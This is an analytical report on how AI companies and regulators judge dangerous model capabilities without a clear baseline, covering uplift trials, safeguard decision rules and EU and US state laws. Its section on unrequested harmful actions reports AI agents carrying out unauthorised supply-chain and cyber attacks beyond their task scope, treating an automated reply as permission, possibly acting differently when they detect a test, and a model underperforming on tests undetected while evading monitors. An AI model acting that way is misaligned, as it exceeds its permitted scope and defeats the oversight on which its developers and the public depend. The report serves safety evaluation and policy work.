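An absolute limit would work better for the pace of progress itself. If the concern is that safety work can't keep up, a doubling of that pace is equally serious whether new chips or AI caused it, and a company could respond without knowing which. The cause matters more for predicting future progress, because progress that depends on buying chips slows when the money runs out, while a self-sustaining loop might not.

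### Harmful actions that nobody requested

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of unrequested attacks by AI models on targets outside the scope of their task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

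Before Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulation with the filters that normally block this kind of activity switched off. Astra often requested permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to define the permitted scope more clearly, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

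Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test on 28 July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the others.

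### What an earlier model's rate can show

Under AISI's test conditions, Astra completed these attacks 29.2% of the time, 4.6 times Sol's rate of 6.3%. A developer that sees such a jump has good reason to find out what happened during training. But the comparison doesn't establish that 6.3% is safe, and if the next model also scored 29.2%, a company that looked only at the change would find nothing wrong.

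The rate also depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another AISI test, in which Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and Sol failed every time. If both models had attempted a supply-chain attack in 30% of runs, and 21% of Sol's attempts and 97% of Astra's had succeeded, the results would be almost exactly the ones AISI found, although Sol would be no better behaved. But AISI reports that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often overall, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

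A result of zero is also hard to interpret. If AISI had run 50 trials of GPT-5.5 and seen no attacks, the model's true attack rate could still be almost 6%, close to Sol's.

A different test can reverse the ranking. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

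Both results can be correct. OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehaviour across ordinary coding work, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to test for a particular kind of failure. One model could behave better than another in ordinary work but worse in the rare situations that resemble AISI's scenario. To tell which model would cause more harm, we would need to know how often those situations arise in real use.

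### What rate would be acceptable

A human baseline adds little here. Clients expect security testers to attack only targets within the agreed scope, and a company would not excuse an agent for breaking that rule because people sometimes break it too. Existing tools don't provide a baseline either. An ordinary program cannot decide to attack on its own, so all of the risk counts as marginal risk, as it does with other risks that AI creates.

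An absolute limit is therefore the most usable of the four positions, but it has to apply to harm in the world rather than to a test score. The rate that a limit allows depends on how often agents face similar situations and how many attacks the safeguards miss:

highest tolerable rate = tolerated attacks per year ÷ (relevant tasks per year × share that safeguards miss)

Suppose that society would tolerate one such attack in ten years, and that safeguards miss 1% of attempts. These invented figures give the following limits, along with the number of test runs without an attack that would support each one with 95% confidence:

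| Relevant tasks per year | Highest tolerable rate | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Sol's 6.3% and Astra's 29.2% are both far above all three limits, so the difference between the models would not change the decision, and more precise tests would not help much. The decision would depend on how well the safeguards work and whether real tasks produce attacks as often as AISI's scenario did. Developers can estimate both from records of actual use.

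To make that possible, developers would have to record how many tasks their agents carry out, as well as how many incidents occur. A report of five incidents means little if nobody knows whether they happened in a thousand tasks or a billion. Testers could count attempted attacks separately from completed ones, so that a more skilful model does not look more aggressive than it is. They could also keep older models available and run them on each new scenario. If they test only the newest model, they cannot tell whether a high rate comes from the model or the scenario.

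These records will be most useful for kinds of failure that have already happened. AISI says earlier incidents helped it design its tests, but that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is still an urgent, unsolved problem.

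## What to do when the evidence cannot settle the question

A company usually has to decide how to release a model before anyone can show whether it is dangerous. Its default can be either to leave extra safeguards off until testers show that the model has a dangerous capability, or to keep them on until testers show that it doesn't.

The choice of default matters when the results are unclear. In 2025, Anthropic tested its models on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would indicate that a model didn't need stricter safeguards, a score above 80% would point to a dangerous capability, and anything in between would call for more testing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and about 64% on the other. On those scores alone, a developer that adds safeguards only when tests show danger would add none, while a developer that adds them unless tests show safety would apply them in full.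 Such cases are more common when there is no baseline, because testers have less idea where to set either threshold.

Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards for any model that had crossed a threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. The main argument for applying them in uncertain cases is that a company can remove unnecessary safeguards later but can't undo a pandemic. The main argument against it is that nobody can prove a model harmless, so a company that waited for proof would restrict every model indefinitely.

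### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, which can show that a model falls below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed it. A school biology exam, for example, would work as a rule-out test for expertise in virology, because anyone who fails it is not an expert, but passing it would not show expertise. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically involve uplift trials.

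Testers need to know what people can do without a model before they can conclude that the model has a dangerous capability. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed biological testing at eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They consider high scores on biology benchmarks very ambiguous, because such tests leave out much of the difficulty of real work. Without a control group, testers also can't tell whether a high-scoring model gives a novice any help that a search engine doesn't.

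Developers also need a baseline to rule a capability out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how they can use expert performance as a limit. If novices using a model still do much worse than experts, developers can take this as evidence that a barrier to an attack remains. This reasoning assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. If an attack takes less skill than that, the limit is too high. Developers also don't know where the limit is unless someone has measured how well experts perform.

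Even with a good baseline, a low score may only mean that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a certain type in a cybersecurity test. When other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most.

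Ho and Berg have more confidence in low scores, and treat poor results on biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk. They disagree with Barnett and Thiergart less than it seems, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, testers only have to find what attackers could find. Testers who have a version of the model without safety training may well find what amateurs could, though probably not what a state's best specialists could. It is harder to rule out that a model is deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected.

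### When safeguards are worth their cost

A company that can rule a capability neither in nor out can still compare the possible loss with the cost of preventing it. Safeguards are worth having if:

probability that the capability is present × loss the safeguards would then prevent > cost of the safeguards

Safeguards have drawbacks, including the harmless uses they block. If they would prevent a loss 50 times as large as those drawbacks, they are justified when the probability of that loss is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%.

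Under this rule, each default also implies a ratio between the potential loss and the cost of the safeguards. Waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the safeguards would prevent a loss of about twice their cost. Demanding 95% confidence that a model is safe makes sense if the loss is about 20 times the cost. Anyone who thinks the loss from a biological attack would be thousands of times the cost of the safeguards should act on a much smaller probability of danger than either default requires.

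People who accept the rule can still disagree about the probability and the loss, and a missing baseline leaves both uncertain. Suppose a model helps novices write good plans for a dangerous project, but nobody knows whether it also helps them in the laboratory. If it does, 6% of novices who use it will succeed. Nobody has measured how many succeed without the model.

| Success without the model | Added by the model | Loss prevented ÷ cost of safeguards | Probability at which safeguards break even |
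|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | 50 | 2% |
| 3% | 3 points | 30 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 1 point | 10 | 10% |

A company that thinks there is a 5% chance that the help carries over should apply the safeguards in the first two cases but not in the last. The baseline can also affect the probability, because many companies define a dangerous capability as "significant" help, and a gain of one percentage point may not count as significant.

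The rule of adding safeguards whenever the expected loss exceeds their cost is least useful for extreme losses. If a loss would be a million times the cost of the safeguards, any probability above one in a million justifies them, and nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion. The rule could then justify restricting almost any model if followed literally. A sensible company would also want some evidence about the particular model, such as a test result close to a threshold.

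If better evidence is due in three months, temporary safeguards cause only three months of inconvenience. Leaving them off in the meantime is much riskier if people can download the model, because the developer can't add them afterwards.

### Four decisions made in doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The uplift ratio in the company's trial was 2.53, below its limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk and well below 5, the level that would have meant significant added risk. All the participants had critical failures. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat the experts on 17, well below the company's threshold of 27.

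Other results were more worrying. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of the two virology tasks, just above the line for a dangerous capability, and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte reported that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic considered the trial result too close to the limit to rule out needing ASL-3.

Sonnet 4's ratio in the same trial was 1.70, and Anthropic released it with weaker safeguards. But the control group's score was so uncertain that Sonnet 4's true ratio could have been as high as 3.5. With a better baseline, Anthropic could have been more confident about both models.

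Ho and Berg considered the Opus 4 decision largely justified. They found no strong evidence that language models enabled amateurs to make biological weapons, but they found enough evidence to make it plausible. The laboratory trial in which novices gained little from such models came out nine months later.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that there was no definitive evidence that it could. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

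According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. If so, a jump in scores doesn't explain the decision. OpenAI had said in June that its models were approaching the High level, and its doubts may have become too serious to ignore.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Whether a model belongs at that level depends on what currently limits attackers, and the data on that are poor.

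**GPT-6 Astra.** On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused any internal work on Astra if that work didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical level. New evidence justified the change. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

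Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It escaped the browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

OpenAI didn't need a human baseline for this decision, because it had watched Astra do most of what the threshold describes. It still had to use some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on only a few. But it only had to judge how widely Astra could repeat these attacks, which is a much narrower question than whether a chatbot would help an unknown novice.

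### The case against precaution

One objection is that temporary safeguards tend to become permanent. If tests can't establish the most a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, then no test result will justify lifting the safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. But by the time those tests are complete, the company may have released a more capable model that raises the same doubt. OpenAI, for example, used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 as it had for ChatGPT agent.

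Defenders can reply that the doubt may last because the danger is growing. OpenAI later reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised in biology, had met the High threshold. This makes OpenAI's concern about ChatGPT agent look reasonable, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT agent was dangerous. A company can also avoid keeping safeguards longer than they are needed by setting a review date and stating which results would be enough to lift them.

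Safeguards also block legitimate research. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop work such as defensive cybersecurity and some tasks that don't appear to involve security. Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose users ask 10 million biology questions a month, and 100 of them come from people planning an attack. A filter that blocks 95% of those 100 questions and 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 harmful questions and about 50,000 harmless ones.

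Companies can make safeguards narrower so that they block fewer legitimate users. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at extended help with weapons, and did not try to block commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also exempts some users from these filters. OpenAI plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's cyber abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme. Such exemptions work best for established institutions, which can easily show who they are, while independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. In cybersecurity, blocking defenders can also leave flaws unfixed, so the safeguards may prevent less harm than the company expects.

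People may also come to discount repeated warnings. Gekker and colleagues caution that overly strict tests can lead people to distrust the results when a real risk appears. The decision rule makes this hard to avoid. A company that applied safeguards every time the probability of danger was 2% would restrict a harmless model about 49 times in 50, even if every decision was sound. People who hear only that a model is "High risk" could reasonably conclude that the company exaggerates.

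The best response is to say how strong the evidence is. OpenAI did this for Astra by announcing first that it couldn't rule out the Critical level and later that the model had reached it. Publishing a probability would be even better, because outsiders could compare a company's estimates with later test results. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, also supports precaution. It recommends OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers.

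### Doubt under commercial pressure

These four decisions favoured caution, but a company under commercial pressure can also use doubt as a reason to do less. Ho and Berg note that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport their findings, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay. As of June 2025, they knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological safety tests.

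If safeguards apply only after someone shows that a model is dangerous, a company that runs no tests will never have to apply them. This is a strong practical argument for requiring companies to show that their models are safe instead, because they control the models and much of the evidence. But that requirement would give them an incentive to rule out danger with tests that are easy to pass.

Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4 could automate AI research shows how little some evidence against a capability can establish. The company asked four of its own researchers whether the model could completely replace a junior colleague. It would treat the capability as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. All four said no. Even if the four had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with about half of the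 company's researchers saying yes. Anthropic described the survey as an initial measure, and the model also scored low on most of the company's automated tests. Without those scores, four employees' opinions would be a weak basis for leaving safeguards off.

### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

A company has less room to explain away an unwelcome result if it has already said what that result would mean. Gekker and colleagues want developers and experts to agree on thresholds while designing a test, when disagreements do less damage than after the results are in. Anthropic chose a threshold in advance for one set of AI research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would count as ruling out the capability, and Opus 4 scored 0.355.

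A plan for an uplift trial with Anthropic's limits might look like this:

| Plausible range for the ratio | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 2.8 | Leave the stricter safeguards off |
| Entirely above 5 | Apply them |
| Anything else | Apply them for now and run a larger trial |

The range matters because a single figure can hide a poor baseline. With Opus 4, Anthropic was more cautious than its written limits required, but another company could use the same discretion to excuse a ratio of 3.

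Planners should also check that each outcome is possible. In Anthropic's trial, the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold ratio would have required a score above 100%. The company's limits included an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. In that case, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 but could not have shown that it was dangerous by the company's own limits. Testing the control group first would have revealed the problem in time to choose better limits.

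The Frontier Model Forum lists what developers can record in advance, including the research questions, scoring criteria and statistical analysis. It adds that such plans are sometimes undesirable, because testers of new systems often discover flaws in a test only while running it. In that case, a developer can publish the original plan alongside any changes and the reasons for them. It could also require outside approval for any change that makes a model look safer.

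Companies can abandon their commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, its policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

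Outside review makes such changes harder to hide. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies separate the people who assess a model from those who decide whether to release it, so that assessors do not face direct pressure from the project. But both groups work for the same employer. Ho and Berg suggest that people might trust tests more if outside bodies ran them, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND, though these bodies may not get access to a model before its release.

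Reviewers also need to see the details. Ho and Berg could not tell where Anthropic's limit of 5 came from, or whether scores in the trial could exceed 100%. Companies have good reason to keep some test questions secret, but publishing a scoring range would not help anyone build a weapon. A company can give reviewers confidential access to the sensitive parts, as Anthropic did when it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. The public would benefit more if those reviewers could also publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the company.

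## How laws and regulators handle an unknown comparison point

A law could settle some of these questions by requiring every developer to make the same comparison. The EU and three US states now regulate the most advanced AI models. Their rules refer to several baselines, including the best existing models, models that anyone can download, and public information. But developers still choose most of their own thresholds, and the rules don't include a figure for what people can do without AI.

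### The EU's moving definition and fixed number

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that pose a "systemic risk". The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to complying with the Act, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

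This baseline moves as models improve. Suppose the best models score 60 on some general test this year and 80 next year. A model that scores 60 counts as having high-impact capabilities now but may not next year, although it could help an attacker just as much. The definition helps direct attention to the newest models, whose dangers people understand least. It always includes the leading model, because that model matches itself, but it doesn't measure how dangerous any model is.

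Ranking models by ability is difficult, so the Act also uses a threshold for training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can work out its model's total without testing the model or any people.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the fixed number would soon stop matching the definition. They had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the European Commission to consider updating the number, making the presumption easier to contest, and adding thresholds based on what models can do.

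The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations can also miss dangerous models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and a model takes 10^25 calculations to train today, an equally capable model will take about 10^24 in two years. The presumption would not apply to the later model. The definition might not cover it either, because the best models would be far ahead by then. In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require another law. SB-53's threshold is 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's.

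The words "specific to" in the EU definition add another comparison, this time with weaker models. If weaker models already create the same risk, a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The Code limits this argument by requiring companies that sign it to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. However, its descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" without specifying whether these are the barriers of 2023 or today's lower ones.

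### Risk tiers that developers write themselves

The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act. A company that signs must define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

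One company could set a tier at twice the success rate of people with a search engine, another at the average score of experts, and another at a fixed test score. All of these are measurable, and the Code does not specify which to use. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so a company that doesn't know the baseline can avoid giving a number. Companies must report how a model's scores compare with human baselines only "where applicable", whereas STREAM asks developers without a human baseline to explain why they don't have one. The Code lists uplift studies as one possible method but does not require them.

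The requirement for a tier that the model has not reached helps with saturated tests. When a model passes the highest tier, the company must add another, describe the safeguards it would need there, and estimate when its models will reach it. Adding a tier doesn't make the present level of risk acceptable, so the company must still justify that level separately.

Companies must also include a safety margin for possible errors, such as testers failing to bring out a model's full ability. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, and its size can determine whether a model counts as having reached a tier. Suppose a company sets a tier at 20% of novices being able to write a dangerous protocol with a model's help, and 14% succeed in its trial. If better prompts and software could raise that rate by half, the true figure might be 21%, and the company should treat the model as having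 reached the tier. If they could raise it by only a third, the figure would be about 19%, just below the tier.

An unknown baseline is a good reason for a wider margin. The Code's introduction supports this by endorsing the precautionary principle, particularly where poor data prevent a complete assessment.

### When no reference model qualifies

A company can avoid some of this work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on tests of general ability and of the relevant danger must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and minor increases that don't materially affect the risk. Its safeguards and behaviour must not be worse in ways that would materially increase the risk.

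Suppose the reference model scores 40 on a general test and 22 on a virology test. A new model that scores 38 and 21 could qualify as similarly safe or safer with respect to biological risk, but one that scores 38 and 30 could not, even though it also scores below the reference model on the general test.

The company must know the reference model well, which usually means having developed it or having full access to it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, in which case it doesn't need an assessment under the Code. Claude Opus 4, for example, qualifies by date, although Anthropic could not rule out that it needed stricter safeguards. A new model would need comparably effective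 safeguards to count as similarly safe.

The Code appears to prevent risk from rising gradually through a chain of such comparisons, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped parts of it.

For a model that qualifies, the company doesn't have to hire outside evaluators, give outside researchers free access after release, update its report every six months or publish a summary. A model that is clearly more capable than every earlier one can't qualify. Its developer must take these steps before release:

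1. Describe how the harm could happen, and gather evidence that doesn't come from testing the model, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts. Any estimate of the baseline would have to start here.
2. Test the model with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers would have. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests.
3. Have qualified outsiders test it as well. If an early search finds none, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty.
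4. Estimate the probability and severity of harm, then apply the risk tiers with a safety margin.
5. Explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable, and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold.

The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable by criteria it wrote itself, not that the model is no worse than an existing one. This resembles the third position, except that the company sets the limit instead of society. As with other absolute limits, the lack of a baseline becomes a problem again when someone has to estimate the risk.

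In the last step, a company could deal with this honestly by writing that its explanation assumes at least 5% of novices can complete the task without AI, and would no longer hold if a trial found a much lower rate. If a trial did find one, the Code would require the company to update its report. Regulators would also know from the company's statement which measurement was most worth paying for.

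If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment they skipped. Six months is a long time if the new evidence concerns a serious danger, but the Code separately requires companies to act when a model's risk is no longer acceptable.

A different provision uses open models as a baseline. A company doesn't need to follow the Code's security measures for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But the provision includes no method for comparing a model that is weaker than the open model overall but stronger at virology. The open model also doesn't have to be safe, so if one company releases the weights of a dangerous model, others can relax the security around all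 their weaker ones, much as they could under the competitor clauses in some safety frameworks. They must still meet the Code's other safety requirements.

### What counts as already public in US state laws

California passed its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

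- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The limits of 50 people and $1 billion are absolute, but they cover only how severe the harm is, not how likely. "Expert-level" help requires a comparison with human experts. For acts without human oversight, the law uses a legal standard instead of a measured baseline. Whether a model's act would count as theft, for example, doesn't depend on how often people commit theft. This standard suits harmful actions that nobody requested, for which a human baseline adds little.

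The definition excludes information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model" (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers made several changes to address opponents' concerns, including adding this exclusion, dropping a requirement for independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

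Information that people can find in a textbook or on an ordinary website doesn't count towards the risk, but information they can get only from other AI models does. A developer therefore can't defend a new model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This rule is close to a pre-AI baseline and helps prevent risk creep, but it has no fixed date, so the baseline moves as people publish more. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a website, it is unclear whether the website or the chatbot counts as the source.

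The exclusion also covers only information, which is part of the help a model can give. Suppose the facts needed for a dangerous experiment are scattered across 30 scientific papers, and a model turns them into a step-by-step plan. The facts were public, but the plan probably wasn't available in a "substantially similar form". The exclusion is even less likely to cover a model's help in finding the mistake in a novice's experiment, because no published source describes that particular experiment. Still, a developer could read "substantially similar" broadly enough to exclude much of what its model does.

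The New York Assembly's version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also contained the exclusion before the final vote. The enacted law closely follows the other states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

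Large developers in all three states must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the California law doesn't prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer can therefore set a threshold by comparing its model with the tools of 2023 or with today's best open model, or without making any comparison.

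Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the bill, an auditor would check each year whether a developer had substantially complied with the rules, and would assess its internal controls. The audit could reveal that the developer had ignored its own threshold, but the auditor would not have to judge whether the threshold used a sensible baseline.

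| Rule | What the model is compared with | Who makes the comparison first |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of systemic risk | The most advanced models, with 10^25 calculations as a stand-in | The developer, which notifies the Commission |
| EU Code, acceptable risk | Risk tiers | The developer, which also writes the tiers |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | An earlier model that qualifies as a reference | The developer |
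| EU Code, security exemption | Any more capable open model | The developer |
| State laws, public information | Public sources other than foundation models | The developer |
| State laws, capability thresholds | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer |

### One result, several verdicts

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with public sources, 30% can with the best open model, and 28% can with a new closed model. The new model is weaker than the open one in every respect. A developer following NIST's guidance, which counts existing AI models among the tools attackers already have, could conclude that the new model adds no risk. Under the EU Code, the developer would not need the listed security measures but would still have to justify the biological risk as acceptable. Under the state laws, the developer could not count the open model as a public source, and the new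 model's gain of 23 percentage points over the public sources could be part of a catastrophic risk.

These conclusions don't contradict each other, because each answers a different question. But an official who hears only that another regulator found "no added risk" could badly misunderstand the result. Regulators would learn more by sharing all three success rates.

A developer that chooses its own baseline partly determines whether its model needs extra safeguards. For example, two companies could have identical models with the 28% result, and both could promise to add safeguards if a model at least doubles novices' success rate. One compares its model with public sources, finds a 5.6-fold gain, and has to add safeguards. The other uses the open model as its baseline, finds no gain, and does not have to add any.

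The first company also takes a greater legal risk. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a company with a strict, specific threshold has more commitments it could violate. GovAI saw a similar problem in Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Publishing the frameworks helps somewhat. Developers in California must explain any material change within 30 days, so outsiders could at least notice a switch from a fixed baseline to a moving one.

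When the baseline is unknown, regulators and companies can err towards too much caution as easily as too little. The EU Code's safety margins add caution, but the Code also calls for assessments and safeguards proportionate to the risk. The state laws cover only "foreseeable and material" risks, and a developer could use an unknown baseline to argue that a risk is neither. A rule specifying who must act on the uncertainty, and how much uncertainty is too much, would prevent more mistakes than another general call for rigorous testing.

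### Penalties and proof

Regulators can enforce some duties without any baseline. They don't need to know how well novices do with a search engine to act against a company that promises to test a model and doesn't, or that fails to publish its framework.

It is much harder to show that a company misled the public about a model's danger. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company says its model gives novices no meaningful help in the laboratory, and cites a trial with the same results as Hong and colleagues'. The company could point out that slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. The state's lawyers could reply that the data were also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. Without a better baseline, the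 lawyers would struggle to prove that the company's statement was unreasonable. They would have a stronger case if the company had claimed the trial proved that AI had no effect.

The baseline matters again after an attack. If a model never prevents anyone from succeeding, the share of successful attackers who needed it is:

share who needed the model = 1 − (success rate without it ÷ success rate with it)

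Suppose 8% of attackers succeed with the model's help:

| Success rate without the model | Share of successful attackers who needed it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 75% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 6% | 25% |

If a court asked whether a particular attacker would probably have failed without the model, the answer would be yes in the first row and no in the last. "Materially contribute" may require less, since a model can substantially help someone who would have succeeded anyway. Williams and colleagues describe asbestos cases in which some courts held every mine operator liable for similar reasons.

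The California law and the New York Legislature's bill penalize developers for failing to publish, report accurately or follow a framework, not for causing a disaster. But causation still matters, because developers must report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. A developer that believed an attacker had used only public information might decide it had nothing to report. When the source of the information is unclear, it would be better to report the incident and explain the doubt, so that investigators can examine it.

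New York's bill also leaves developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. It doesn't let victims sue over violations of the bill, but they keep their rights under other laws. In a lawsuit under those laws, both sides would have a reason to argue about what the attacker could have done without the model.

Most of these rules are so new that courts have had little chance to interpret them. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Illinois's audits begin a year later, and its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million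 for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the exclusion for public information, so developers may have to wait for a court case to learn what "substantially similar" means.

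### Lessons from trains and medical devices

Older industries have also had to judge new products against existing ones. Williams and colleagues describe a European transport principle that requires a new railway to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. If the existing line has two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, a new line with an expected three would fail. Because the comparison covers the total risk, engineers can accept slightly more danger on the platforms if they make the tracks safer.

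The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule resembles the railway rule but is stricter in one way, because a lower score on one test can't make up for a materially higher score on another. The main difference is that railways have a better baseline, with long accident records and new lines that do much the same job as old ones. AI models have short records, and each generation can do things the last could not.

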